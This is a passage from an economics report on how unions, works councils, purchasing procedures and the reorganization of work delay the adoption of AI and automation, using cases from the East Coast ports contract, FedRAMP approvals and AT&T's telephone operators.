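The largest study, *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023), found no sign of resistance. It used a survey of more than 20,000 European establishments (sites such as a factory or branch office). Sites where a union, works council or similar body represented the staff were more likely to use robots and other advanced digital tools. An earlier version of the paper, *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), covers 28 countries and found the same for robots.

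Belloc and colleagues suggest that employee representatives influence workplace practices in ways that make workers and new technology more useful to each other. For example, a robot that runs sixteen hours a day needs staff who accept new shifts and training. A manager may find it easier to negotiate both with a works council than with 200 individual employees.

German studies are less favourable to works councils. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2018), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, combined a 2016 survey of establishments with records on their employees. Sites with a works council had significantly less digital technology than sites without one. But where many employees did physically demanding work, and so had more to gain from machines that do the lifting, sites with a council had more.

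In *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils*, Stettes analysed a 2022 survey of German companies and found no significant difference in the number of digital technologies used by companies with and without employee representation. The finding carries some weight because Stettes writes for the German Economic Institute, an employer-funded body that might be expected to look hard for evidence that works councils hold companies back.

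### Why the studies disagree

Large sites are more likely to have both a works council and robots, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 small sites and 200 large ones, 10% of the small sites and 80% of the large ones have a council. Whether or not they have a council, 5% of small sites and 30% of large ones use robots. Councils have no effect here, yet about 20% of the sites with a council use robots, compared with about 6% of the sites without.

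Researchers adjust for differences between sites, but only for those the survey recorded. Good relations between managers and staff, for instance, could lead to both a works council and successful use of robots, which would make councils appear to help adoption. The bias can also go the other way. In Germany a council exists only where employees elect one, and they have most reason to do so when they fear for their jobs. If many of their employers lack the money for new software, councils will appear to slow adoption.

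Technology can also change how many workers are in unions. Anelli studied union membership by region and industry in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018, and found that it fell in regions more exposed to industrial robots, mainly because jobs moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weak ones. Membership did not clearly fall within the industries that automated. A comparison of regions at a single date could therefore show fewer union members where there are more robots, even if unions had never opposed robots.

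The measured effect of a delay also depends on when the survey is taken. Suppose representation delays a technology by two years, and use grows along a logistic curve at a rate of 0.5 a year, which is about how fast AI is now spreading among American firms. When 5% of sites without representation use the technology, about 2% of sites with representation do, and a survey could easily miss the difference. When use reaches 50% at sites without representation, it is 27% at sites with it. When use reaches 95% at sites without representation, the gap is seven or eight points. A difference in timing could explain why one German study found an effect and the other did not, but it could not explain why Belloc and colleagues found that sites with representation were ahead.

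Legal rights also differ between countries, and an average over 28 countries mixes them. German employers need the works council's agreement before they introduce technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This covers a lot of office software, because most of it records who did what and when. In January 2024, however, a labour court in Hamburg refused a works council's request to stop staff from using ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts, so the employer could not see what they did with it. In many other countries, employee representatives can only give an opinion.

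All these studies record whether a site has a technology, or how many technologies it has, but not how much of the work people do with it. A council that accepted a robot on condition that it never ran at night would not appear as an obstacle in their data.

### Norway and comparisons between countries

A better test needs a change in union strength that is unrelated to technology. Norway quadrupled its maximum tax deduction for union dues between 2002 and 2010, which made membership much cheaper for some workers. *Trade unions and the process of technological change* (Kostol and Svarstad, 2023) uses this change to study the influence of unions on technology in every Norwegian workplace from 2000 to 2014. This method handles the selection problem far better than a survey at a single date. It does not separate a union's power to object from its effect on wages, since a larger union may increase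 both. Results from Norway, where unions are strong and employers are used to negotiating with them, also may not apply to an American insurer.

In *Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation*, Bryson and Dale-Olsen (2021) present theory and evidence against the mostly pessimistic view of unions and innovation in early research.

Countries where union membership was more common in 1994 added more robots per thousand workers between 1995 and 2015, even after adjusting for how many robots they had at the start and for economic and demographic differences. One possible reason is that workers can demand more from a company with a lot of money tied up in a factory, because the factory earns nothing during a strike, and this gives the company more to gain from needing fewer workers. The hold-up problem has the opposite effect, since a union that can claim part of the saving makes the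 company less willing to buy robots. The comparison suggests that the first effect was at least as strong as the second in manufacturing, but there are few countries to compare, and those with strong unions differ from the others in many ways.

National union membership figures are also a poor guide to any one factory. *Digitalisation, unions and 'country-effect'* (Lloyd and Payne, 2025) compares food and drink processing in Norway and Britain, and separates the reach of national institutions from the strength of the union at each workplace. The strongest plant union in Britain may have more say over a new packing line than the weakest one in Norway.

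Strong unions may instead influence what happens to workers after companies install robots. Research on German local labour markets has found that robots displaced workers mainly in areas with weaker unions. That would fit a bargain in which unions accept the robots and companies keep their existing staff.

Forecasters have no good statistical reason to assume that unionized workplaces generally adopt new technology years later than others. For robots in manufacturing, the best guess for the average effect is close to zero, and it could be positive. The evidence on office software is thinner and more mixed. Even if the average effect is near zero, individual contracts could still block a technology completely.

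### The East Coast ports contract

The clearest current example is the *Master Contract* for container ports from Maine to Texas. It is between the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents the dockworkers, and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. The contract is dated March 11, 2025 and runs from October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2030. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reports that it covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports.

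| Technology | Rule until September 30, 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment | Ban |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Ban |
| AI or other automation for clerical work | Ban, with some provision for review |
| Remotely operated yard cranes | Permission, if a union operator controls the movement of cargo |
| Other new technology | Permission after agreement on staffing, or after arbitration |
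| Minor technology that changes no jobs or hours | Permission if both sides' representatives agree, with an answer within 15 days |

The contract bans full automation but defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so equipment with one person in control could fall outside the ban. The employer would still have to negotiate how many people to employ on it, because it would be new technology. New yard cranes must have at least one operator each whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. One person therefore cannot run several cranes at those times, which removes much of the saving from remote control.

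For technology outside the bans, the contract sets a timetable. The employer must notify a joint committee in writing before buying anything. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree. If they fail, the committee has 30 days to settle what remains, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the arbitration. These steps take up to 210 days, not counting the hearings, and only mutual agreement can extend them. The employer may run a demonstration of about 30 days during the local talks. Each agreement applies to one port or terminal, so a company with five terminals may have to go through the process five times.

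An operator that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The top basic wage will be $63 an hour in the contract's last year, or $126,000 for 2,000 hours. A year of fines therefore costs about as much as 29 full-time workers on that wage, before benefits and overtime. The operator of a large terminal that could replace more workers than that might find the fines worth paying. The stronger deterrent is that the union may withhold labour from an operator that refuses to admit a violation.

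The clerical clause matters most for AI. Clerks at these ports record containers as they arrive and leave, plan how to load ships and keep time sheets, and much of this resembles office work that AI can already do elsewhere. The contract forbids employers to use "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" for it. But the next sentence requires employers to bring technology that affects clerks' jobs to the joint committee, and gives optical character recognition, which reads container numbers from images, as an example. The committee would have nothing to decide if the ban were absolute, so an arbitrator may eventually have to say which sentence prevails.

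A separate work rule requires gate clerks to check every container movement by eye, in real time, not from a recording, to confirm that it matches the appointment system. The rule would still require these clerks even if software read every container number perfectly.

The previous contract, which ran to September 2024, also banned fully automated terminals and allowed partial automation only with protections for workers (S&P Global, 2023). On the West Coast, the dockworkers' union made allowances for automation in earlier contracts. S&P Global reports that the union had little success in offsetting those allowances in its 2023 negotiations, which instead dealt with how many mechanics to assign to existing automated terminals.

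The two coasts are a fairly good comparison because the work is similar but the rights to refuse automation differ. The comparison suggests that the ban has slowed deployment, but it does not show by how much, because some East Coast operators would not have built a fully automated terminal anyway. These terminals are expensive and pay off only with enough traffic.

The contract also increases the reward for automating later. It raises the top wage from $39 to $63 an hour, so replacing a worker at that wage will save employers 62% more when the ban expires. To keep the ban, the union will have to negotiate it again in 2030 with employers who have more to gain from ending it.

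Payments that unions win over a new technology can last for decades. Under one contract clause, employers still pay a royalty of $1 a ton, which began in 1960, on shipping containers that workers outside the union pack or unpack. They added a second dollar in 1971 and a third in 1977. Inflation has taken about nine-tenths of the value of the first dollar, and the royalties did not stop containers from taking over the trade.

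### Hyundai's robots

Hyundai Motor owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and plans to use humanoid robots at its plant in Georgia from 2028 and later at its other factories. On January 22, 2026, its South Korean union said that it would not accept a single robot without an agreement between the union and management, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). Asia Business Daily quotes the union as saying in the same statement that workers would not welcome Atlas under any circumstances.

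*Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reported in June that the union was ready to strike for job protection from the robots. The union held partial strikes from July and, on August 21, its first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) reports that the strikes totaled 60 hours and cost Hyundai about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (roughly $1.7 billion) in lost sales.

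Hyundai Motor's settlement with its union does not ban robots or give the union the right of consent it had demanded. According to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), the two sides agreed to discuss employment when Hyundai introduces new businesses. Hyundai said they would also share information about new projects, and that both regarded AI and robotics as essential to the company. The union also won 500 new technical jobs by 2028, a 4.1% rise in basic pay and a large bonus. Members approved the deal with 61.6% of the votes cast, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026).

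iNews24 lists pay, the retirement age, bonuses and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the main disputes and does not mention robots, so it would be a mistake to attribute the $1.7 billion to robots. The union may have valued protection from robots less than its January statement implied, or it may have decided to fight over them later, since the first robots were still about two years away.

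Nobody yet knows whether Hyundai's Korean union has slowed deployment. The published plan for Georgia did not change after the strike, but the union does not represent the workers there. Hyundai may have chosen a new American plant partly for that reason, or because a new plant is easier to fit with robots. If the union matters, the effect will appear as a gap in deployment between the American and Korean factories, which a forecast for the whole company could miss.

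### French courts and AI pilots

In France, an employer must inform and consult the company's works council, the *comité social et économique*, before introducing new technology. The council's opinion is not binding, but a company that skips the consultation can be taken to court. In the best-known case involving AI, the company had to stop using its tools.

A French works council complained that its company had started using AI applications without waiting for the council's opinion. The company replied that it was only testing them, so it did not yet have to consult anyone. On February 14, 2025, a judge in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation was over, according to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French weekly on employment law. The pilot had been running for several months, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins says all the employees concerned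 had used the tools at least partly during that time. The judge treated this as a first stage of deployment.

The order prohibited the tools only until the consultation ended, and the consultation had a time limit. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* recommends that employers allow for a delay of one month, or two if the council calls in an expert. A company that starts the consultation while it is still choosing a supplier may lose no time. The company in Nanterre lost more because it had to withdraw tools already in use and faced the cost and uncertainty of a court case.

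Other French judges have ruled the same way, though not always. France's highest court for civil and employment cases, the Cour de cassation (2024), had already held that a judge may suspend a measure until the employer consults the council. *L’IA suspendue*, by the law firm CMS, describes another AI case, in which a court in Créteil ruled for the works council in July 2025. In February 2026, however, a court in Paris decided that introducing Microsoft's Copilot 365 was not an important enough project to require consultation. CMS's commentary on that case, *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*, argues that a company need not consult about a short pilot if it has not yet decided to deploy the tool, though a prolonged pilot may require consultation.

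These rulings probably also affect companies that never go to court, at least somewhat. A cautious legal department may advise consulting before every pilot, which adds a month or two to projects that might not have needed consultation. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but a two-month delay is short compared with the six-year American ports contract.

### Hollywood's 2023 contracts

American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and actors for 118. The writers' contract, which ran until May 1, 2026, did not forbid studios to use AI, but AI could not count as a writer, and material it produced could not reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios could not require writers to use AI and had to tell them if any material they were given was produced by AI. Writers could use AI with the studio's consent.

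The actors' contract, which ran until June 30, 2026, required studios to get a performer's informed consent before making or using a digital copy of that performer, and generally to pay for its use. A studio using a wholly artificial performer had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

Most of these terms let studios decide whether to use AI but reduce the savings from using it. If a studio must pay a writer the same fee for rewriting an AI draft as for writing from scratch, it saves less by using the draft. The contracts probably discouraged some uses of AI for this reason. There is no good measure of how much, because studios rarely reveal how they use AI in development and there is no similar industry without the contracts for comparison.

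### How much AI-exposed work these terms reach

Even a complete ban affects a forecast only in proportion to the work it covers. The 24,000 dockworkers covered by the East Coast contract are about 0.015% of American workers. Unions are spread unevenly across the economy, according to 2024 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Group of American workers | Approximate share in a union |
|---|---|
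| All employees | 10% |
| Public sector | 32% |
| Private sector | 6% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 16% |
| Office and administrative support jobs | a little under 10% |
| Finance, and professional and technical services | 1–2% |

Union contracts also cover some workers who have not joined the union, which raises the overall share covered to about 11%. Coverage is lowest in finance and in professional services such as law, accounting and consulting, where much of the work is reading and writing documents. If every union contract in those industries banned AI until 2030, at least 95% of the work would still be outside the bans. Transportation is more unionized, but language models can do less of its work, and automating driving and loading depends more on robots and autonomous vehicles.

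In the United States, union contracts could matter most for AI in the public sector. It has a lot of clerical work and most of the country's schoolteachers, and about a third of its workers are in unions. But the share of workers covered by a contract is a poor measure of unions' power over technology. Federal law lets each federal agency decide whether to bargain over the technology it uses in its work. Rules for state and local governments vary, and a teachers' contract may cover class sizes in detail but not software that marks homework.

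Employee representation covers far more workers in Europe than in the United States. Collective agreements cover almost all French employees, and French companies with at least 50 staff must consult a works council. In Germany, about four in ten private-sector employees have a works council at their workplace, which can withhold consent to software that can monitor employees. A typical French office worker is thus far more likely than an American one to have representatives whom the employer must inform before introducing an AI tool. In most cases, those representatives can only delay the tool by a month or two.

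## How purchasing procedures slow deployment

Nearly all American office workers are employed by organizations with rules about buying software, while few have a union contract. These purchasing rules can cause procurement inertia, delaying an AI tool for a year or more even if every manager and employee wants it.

### The steps in a purchase

Suppose the invented company's head of legal now supports the contract-review tool. Because the company is large, the purchase has to go through the steps below. Their lengths are invented, except for the budget wait, which averages 26 weeks if the company sets budgets once a year and needs arise evenly through the year.

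| Step | Purpose | Where it stalls | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Decide what the tool must do | Departments want different things | 4 |
| Budget | Choose between competing uses of money | The next round is months away | 26 |
| Pilot | See whether the tool works on the company's own contracts | Nobody set a pass mark, so the trial drags on | 12 |
| Security and privacy review | Check who can see the contracts and where the supplier keeps them | Reviewers wait for the supplier's answers | 10 |
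| Legal terms | Settle liability and confidentiality | Each side insists on its own standard contract | 6 |
| Competitive tender | Get a good price and prevent favouritism | Vague criteria, or a complaint from a losing bidder | 14 |
| Integration | Connect the tool to the company's files and logins | The company's engineers have other work | 12 |
| Renewal | Decide whether to keep paying | The price rises, or the first budget has run out | – |

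The steps before renewal take 84 weeks if the company does them one after another. Running the pilot while it waits for the budget saves 12 weeks. If it also runs the security review, the legal negotiation and the tender at the same time, those three steps take 14 weeks in total, the length of the tender, instead of 30. The purchase then takes 56 weeks, although every step is as long as before.

Speeding up a single step may also not help if the steps overlap. Halving the legal negotiation saves three weeks when the steps run one after another, but nothing when they overlap, because the company is still waiting for the tender. Overlapping the steps also saves less time than their average lengths suggest. Suppose two reviews each take either 4 or 12 weeks, with equal odds. Each averages 8 weeks, but running them together takes 10 weeks on average, because the company waits 12 weeks unless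 both are short, which happens a quarter of the time.

The tool would cost $500,000 to set up and would save the company about $5,800 a week. If a better product will make it worthless three years from now, the company would gain $400,000 after set-up costs by starting at once. If the purchase takes 56 weeks, the gain falls to about $77,000. If it takes 84 weeks, only 72 weeks of savings remain, worth about $415,000, which is less than the set-up cost. A slow enough procedure can therefore make a good investment unprofitable, and the company may then correctly decide not to buy the tool.

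Companies have a reason to keep the steps in sequence, because lawyers waste their time if they negotiate with a supplier that later fails the security review. A strict sequence makes sense when an early step takes little effort and often ends the purchase, but not when almost every purchase passes it.

### How long it takes to award a contract

The US Department of Defense has unusually good data on contract awards because Congress ordered it to measure how long they take. *Defense Contracts* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, covers about 235,000 awards of more than $250,000 in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. The median time from inviting offers to signing fell from 41 days to 32. For information technology contracts, the median over the whole period was 25 days.

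These times are short mainly because more than three-quarters of the awards were orders under an umbrella contract, which fixes the general terms in advance. The table compares orders with new stand-alone contracts of similar value.

| Value of the award | New contract, median days | Order under an existing contract, median days |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to under $10 million | 90 | 18 |
| $10 million to under $50 million | 132 | 76 |
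| $50 million to under $250 million | 213 | 134 |
| $250 million or more | 322 | 129 |

For awards under $10 million, placing an order under an existing umbrella contract takes about ten weeks less than writing a new contract. Part of the difference may be because agencies place orders for familiar things and write new contracts for unusual ones. The umbrella contract also has to be set up first, which took a median of 179 days.

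Competition seems to make little difference overall to how long awards take. In 2022 the median was 31 days with competition and 35 days without. But competition seems to slow the largest deals. For umbrella contracts worth $50 million or more, the median with competition rose from 185 days in 2019 to 308 in 2022, while the median without it fell from 292 to 235.

GAO starts counting time only when the department invites offers, so its figures leave out most of the planning. The department's tracker for contracts above $250 million lists four earlier milestones, including an approved plan, a funded request and finished requirements. GAO found gaps in the tracker's data, so how long this earlier stage takes is uncertain.

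Private companies can usually buy software without inviting competing bids, and they rarely publish how long a purchase takes. Software sellers and their investors do publish "sales cycles", usually the time from serious contact with a customer to a signed contract. These figures are an incomplete measure of deployment time because they generally exclude sales that fell through and the integration work that follows signing.

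### Security approval for cloud services

A federal agency that wants to use AI running on a supplier's computers must also go through FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. One agency checks a service thoroughly and others reuse the results. In the usual process, described in GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), the supplier finds an agency to sponsor it and writes a security plan, and an independent assessor tests the service. The sponsor reviews the evidence and authorizes its own use. FedRAMP's office then reviews the file and lists the service as authorized. Every other agency still decides for itself whether to authorize the service.

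An agency that sponsors a cloud service pays for a check that other agencies use. The agencies GAO questioned put their costs at between $12,000 and $706,000 per service, and the Department of Veterans Affairs estimated about $380,000 for each of the 27 it had sponsored. Suppliers estimated their own costs at $300,000 to $3.7 million. By April 2023 there were 300 authorized services, and the 24 major agencies held 1,478 authorizations to use them, or about five per service. Each agency does better if another one sponsors, which may explain why suppliers told GAO that sponsors were hard to find. Suppliers and agencies also complained of slow replies at every stage. The rule did not always cause delay, since nine agencies reported using cloud services without the required authorization.

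A queue caused much of the delay at the end of the process. According to FedRAMP (2025), nearly 90 services were waiting for final review at the start of fiscal year 2025, and the program planned to complete 50 that year. At that rate, clearing the queue would take about 1.8 years. Final authorization was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and a new supplier that found a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

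FedRAMP then moved nearly all its staff to the backlog. Its board also changed the purpose of the final review from trying to remove all risk to ensuring that agencies had enough information to judge the risk. The program completed 131 authorizations by the traditional route that year.

The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced in August 2025 that it had cut the time for authorizations from an average of over a year to about five weeks (GSA 2025). A July post from FedRAMP (2025) gives "under five weeks" as the typical review time for files in its own queue, which leaves out the earlier search for a sponsor, security plan, outside test and sponsor's review. Cutting about a year from a process of two to three years still leaves one to two years.

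The outside test is probably a small part of the remaining time. Lazarus Alliance's *2026 FedRAMP Assessment* reports a median of 42 business days, a little over eight weeks, from the start of the test to a draft report. The company sells these assessments and measured only 12. The assessors had to ask for more evidence in 11 of them.

In August 2025, FedRAMP introduced a faster approval process for conversational AI. To qualify, a service needed demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers, and its supplier had to be able to meet the security requirements within two months (FedRAMP, 2025). ChatGPT Enterprise joined the priority list on September 2, according to FedRAMP's public log. OpenAI planned to finish approval for low-risk uses by early November, but the government was shut down from October 1 to November 12.

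On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the moderate level, the level of about three-quarters of the authorizations agencies held in GAO's data. This target was harder than November's, so the gap between the dates is not simply a delay. But approval took nearly eight months for a well-funded supplier with priority treatment and eager customers, so an ordinary supplier should expect to need longer.

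OpenAI used a new route called FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on paperwork. FedRAMP planned to open it to all low- and moderate-risk services by the end of March 2026. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) declared it widely available in June, and FedRAMP (2026) then set August 31 as the opening date for the new mid-level category, five months later than planned. According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x*, a post for the compliance-software company Secureframe, the first full mid-level certification went to Perplexity's enterprise product on October 29. OpenAI had been approved earlier, under lighter pilot requirements.

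Suppliers may also have to wait for permission to change an approved product. FedRAMP quotes a 2023 complaint from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, that reviews of new products often took 12 to 18 months and reviews of significant changes 4 to 12 months. The trade group has an obvious interest, but waits that long would be a serious problem for AI suppliers, which may release several models a year. FedRAMP is now replacing permission with notification for many such changes, and OpenAI uses this process to add features.

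### Buying through contracts that already exist

A buyer can skip a purchasing step that someone has already completed. In August 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that agencies can order from. The suppliers then offered their products for almost nothing. OpenAI charged $1 per agency, and Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform* reports a price of $0.47 for Google's tools.

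The standing contracts removed most of the work of a tender, and the price removed most of the budget problem. Under GSA's buying guide, agencies can also buy cloud services that are still in the process of getting FedRAMP authorization, so they may not have had to wait for ChatGPT's approval in April. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access to AI. That figure covers everyone with access, whether or not they use it.

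These deals postponed some purchasing decisions until renewal. The offers for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were due to end on September 30, 2026. In August, FedScoop could find no public plan for what would follow. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, argued that agencies would have less bargaining power once their staff depended on the tools. In September, GSA announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI that offers half-price access, charges by use and has no minimum order.

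GSA says the new agreement supports two White House budget office memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it efficiently. Paying by use lets an agency start small, but it makes the bill hard to predict, which is awkward because the agency has to request its money in advance.

Companies use several shortcuts around slow purchasing procedures. An AI feature may arrive in software a company already pays for, as when Microsoft adds its Copilot assistant to its office programs. Cloud marketplaces let a customer buy other suppliers' software through its existing account with a company such as Amazon or Microsoft. A department can also buy self-service subscriptions for a few users by card, in an amount too small to need central approval. If the employer has not approved the tool, this counts as unofficial use.

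The table shows how much time each shortcut could save in the invented company's 84-week purchase.

| Route | Steps it removes | Weeks left | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace | Legal terms and tender | 64 | The company still needs a budget |
| AI in software already under contract | Budget, legal terms and tender | 38 | The choice is limited to the current supplier's product |
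| Self-service subscription | Nearly all, for a few users | Under 1 | The tool isn't connected to the company's files, and nobody may have checked its security |

These are best cases. A marketplace supplier may still want to negotiate, and a software company may charge extra for the AI.

Purchasing shortcuts favour general assistants over specialized tools, and established suppliers over new ones. A legal department might have an assistant in its word processor within months but wait more than a year for contract-review software.

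### The "95%" figure

A widely quoted statistic seems to show that almost all corporate AI projects fail before they reach regular use. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab's Project NANDA. They interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, and they describe their findings as preliminary.

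The figure has circulated in several forms. THE Journal's *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* (2025) cites the report for the claim that 95% of organizations see no return, but also quotes its statement that "5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value". The first percentage is of organizations and the second is of pilots, and one organization can run many pilots. Fortune (2025) reported a third measure, that about 5% of pilot programs achieved rapid revenue growth.

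Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) looked for the source of the MIT report's 95% figure and found that the closest the report came to a calculation was a chart of how many organizations had reached each stage. According to Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, a consultancy's summary, 60% of organizations had evaluated an enterprise-grade system, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in production. The other 95% therefore consists of 40% that had never evaluated one, 40% that had evaluated one but not piloted it, and 15% that had piloted one but not reached production. A quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot reached production.

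If these are percentages of the 52 organizations, 5% is two or three of them and 20% is about ten. The research lasted only from January to June 2025. According to the same report, moving from pilot to wide use takes about nine months in large companies and 90 days in mid-sized ones. If this is right, many large companies' pilots could not have reached wide use before the research ended. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) notes in a February episode that the quarter that succeeded did so within six months and by a very demanding standard.

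A pilot can succeed without measurably affecting profit. For example, lawyers may review contracts faster while the company keeps the same number of lawyers. A pilot is also useful if the company learns from it that the tool misses too many clauses, and then stops.

The researchers may also have had an interest in the result. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) points out that NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents and might benefit if current methods looked inadequate. The article found no sign that the team had skewed its results. Wiblin says all the researchers were developing or selling the kind of technology the report recommends.

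*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026), by an employee of the technology-services company HCLTech, still repeats the figure as a failure rate for pilots. Costa argues that a project must pass six organizational stages and that moderate losses at each are enough to leave only a single-digit percentage of projects. The arithmetic is correct. If 60% of projects pass each stage, only 4.7% pass all six. A long sequence of stages can therefore reduce the number of completed purchases as well as delay them. But Costa's rates are illustrative, and different ones could produce almost any survival rate.

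In the report, more than 80% of organizations had explored or piloted general tools such as ChatGPT, and about 40% had deployed them, roughly half of those that tried them. Only one in twelve organizations that evaluated an enterprise-grade system had it in production. This gap is consistent with general tools being easier to buy, but they are also easier to set up, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from purchasing.

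### Useful checks and waiting time

Ten weeks of security review costs the hypothetical company about $58,000 in lost savings. If the review lowers the chance of a $5 million data leak by two percentage points, it reduces expected losses by $100,000, so the company should keep it.

If a request waits eight weeks before reviewers do two weeks of work, the wait costs the company about $46,000 and adds no protection. This loss counts as inertia only if avoiding it would cost less. Hiring another reviewer at $150,000 a year would not be worthwhile for one such tool, but it would be if four or more tools faced the same wait each year.

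FedRAMP's backlog suggests that waiting can account for most of the time a long review takes. The program's final step went from over a year to under five weeks, mainly because staff moved to it from other work. Less thorough reviews may have saved some of that time, since the board also told reviewers to stop trying to remove all risk. It is too early to tell whether agencies will suffer more security failures as a result.

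AI systems do raise issues that need review. Costa describes a common one, which is that an assistant must show each user only the information that user is allowed to see. If a tool ignored these limits, a pilot with five senior lawyers who may read every contract would not reveal the problem. It would appear only when the company gave the tool to everyone. The review that catches it adds weeks to the purchase, but a company that skipped the review might have to withdraw the tool.

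Similar obstacles appear outside companies and governments. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 15 AI specialists and technology leaders at environmental, humanitarian and development organizations in Europe, North America, Asia and the Middle East. Staff used AI individually, but their organizations had not made it standard practice, for reasons that included scattered data, too little expertise, dependence on suppliers, ethical concerns and institutional inertia. The interviews cannot show how much each reason mattered. Some of the organizations would limit or refuse AI if it conflicted with their neutrality or the trust of the communities they serve. Such a refusal is not procurement inertia, because buying the tool faster would not have served the organization's interests.

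## Delay from reorganizing work

An organization can want a technology, have the money and approvals for it, and still need years to use it because the surrounding work has to change first. A company that lets AI approve routine contracts must decide who signs them, who answers for mistakes, how the purchasing staff learn that a contract is ready and what the lawyers will do instead. This delay can occur even when everyone involved favours the change. Economists have studied it much more than resistance.

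### Ninety years to automate the telephone operator

The best-documented case is AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network for about a century. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to study why AT&T took so long to automate the work of telephone operators.

Early telephones had no dial, so a caller gave a number to an operator, who connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Operators made up about 65% of American telephone workers in 1920. Their work became harder as cities grew, because the number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of subscribers. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is just under 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. In a large city, a call could pass through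 two or three operators.

Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889, and the first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892 (Price 2019, *Goodbye, Operator*). AT&T tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved service. In 1917 it began advising its regional companies to install automatic switches in large cities, where it expected them to reduce the number of operators by 70–80%. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978.

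AT&T recommended the automatic telephone switch 28 years after its invention. Dial service took another 23 years to reach 60% of the company's telephones, and converting the rest took 38 more. These periods probably had different causes.

### What depended on the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that AT&T had built its whole business around the operators. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers, helped callers who had a wrong number and summoned the police. Their wages were the main cost that varied with the number of calls, so the company's accounts and the prices that regulators approved also depended on those wages.

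A telephone exchange that replaced its operators needed new equipment and sometimes a new building. It also had to hire maintenance staff and find another way to handle bills and emergencies. Every subscriber needed a telephone with a dial, a new directory and lessons in dialling. Dial exchanges also had to connect with the manual ones that remained. Preparing an exchange usually took two or three years, though the changeover took minutes.

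Telephone numbers were a less obvious obstacle. In cities with several exchanges, a number consisted of the exchange's name and four digits, and callers could not dial a name. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the digits on the dial, so callers could dial the start of the name.

Census records show some of the reorganization. Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which got dial service before the 1940 census. Their estimates imply that dial service cut the number of operators by about 36% and total telephone employment by about 23%. (They describe the falls as nearly 50% and 30%, but their estimates are in logarithms, which convert to the smaller percentages.) The numbers of clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers rose by 7% to 14%.

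### Why half the change can be worse than none

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how these links can stop a profitable technology. A company has several activities, such as billing and customer service, and each has a task of its own. One further task, here connecting calls, is part of every activity. The company can do each task by hand or by machine. The cost of activity i is

1 − ½α(x₀ + xᵢ) − β (the last term only if x₀ = xᵢ)

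where x₀ is 1 if machines do the shared task and 0 if people do, and xᵢ is the same for the activity's own task. Automating a task saves ½α. The company also saves β when it does both tasks in the same way, because billing by hand works better with tickets that operators write by hand.

Suppose a company has ten activities, α is 0.3, β is 0.2 and each task costs $1 million to automate. In dollars, and leaving out the model's extra cost for complexity and any change in prices or sales, the choices are:

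| What the company automates | Cost per unit | Investment | Gain on 1 million units | Gain on 10 million units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8.00 | – | – | – |
| Only the shared task | $8.50 | $1 million | –$1.5 million | –$6 million |
| Everything | $5.00 | $11 million | –$8 million | $19 million |

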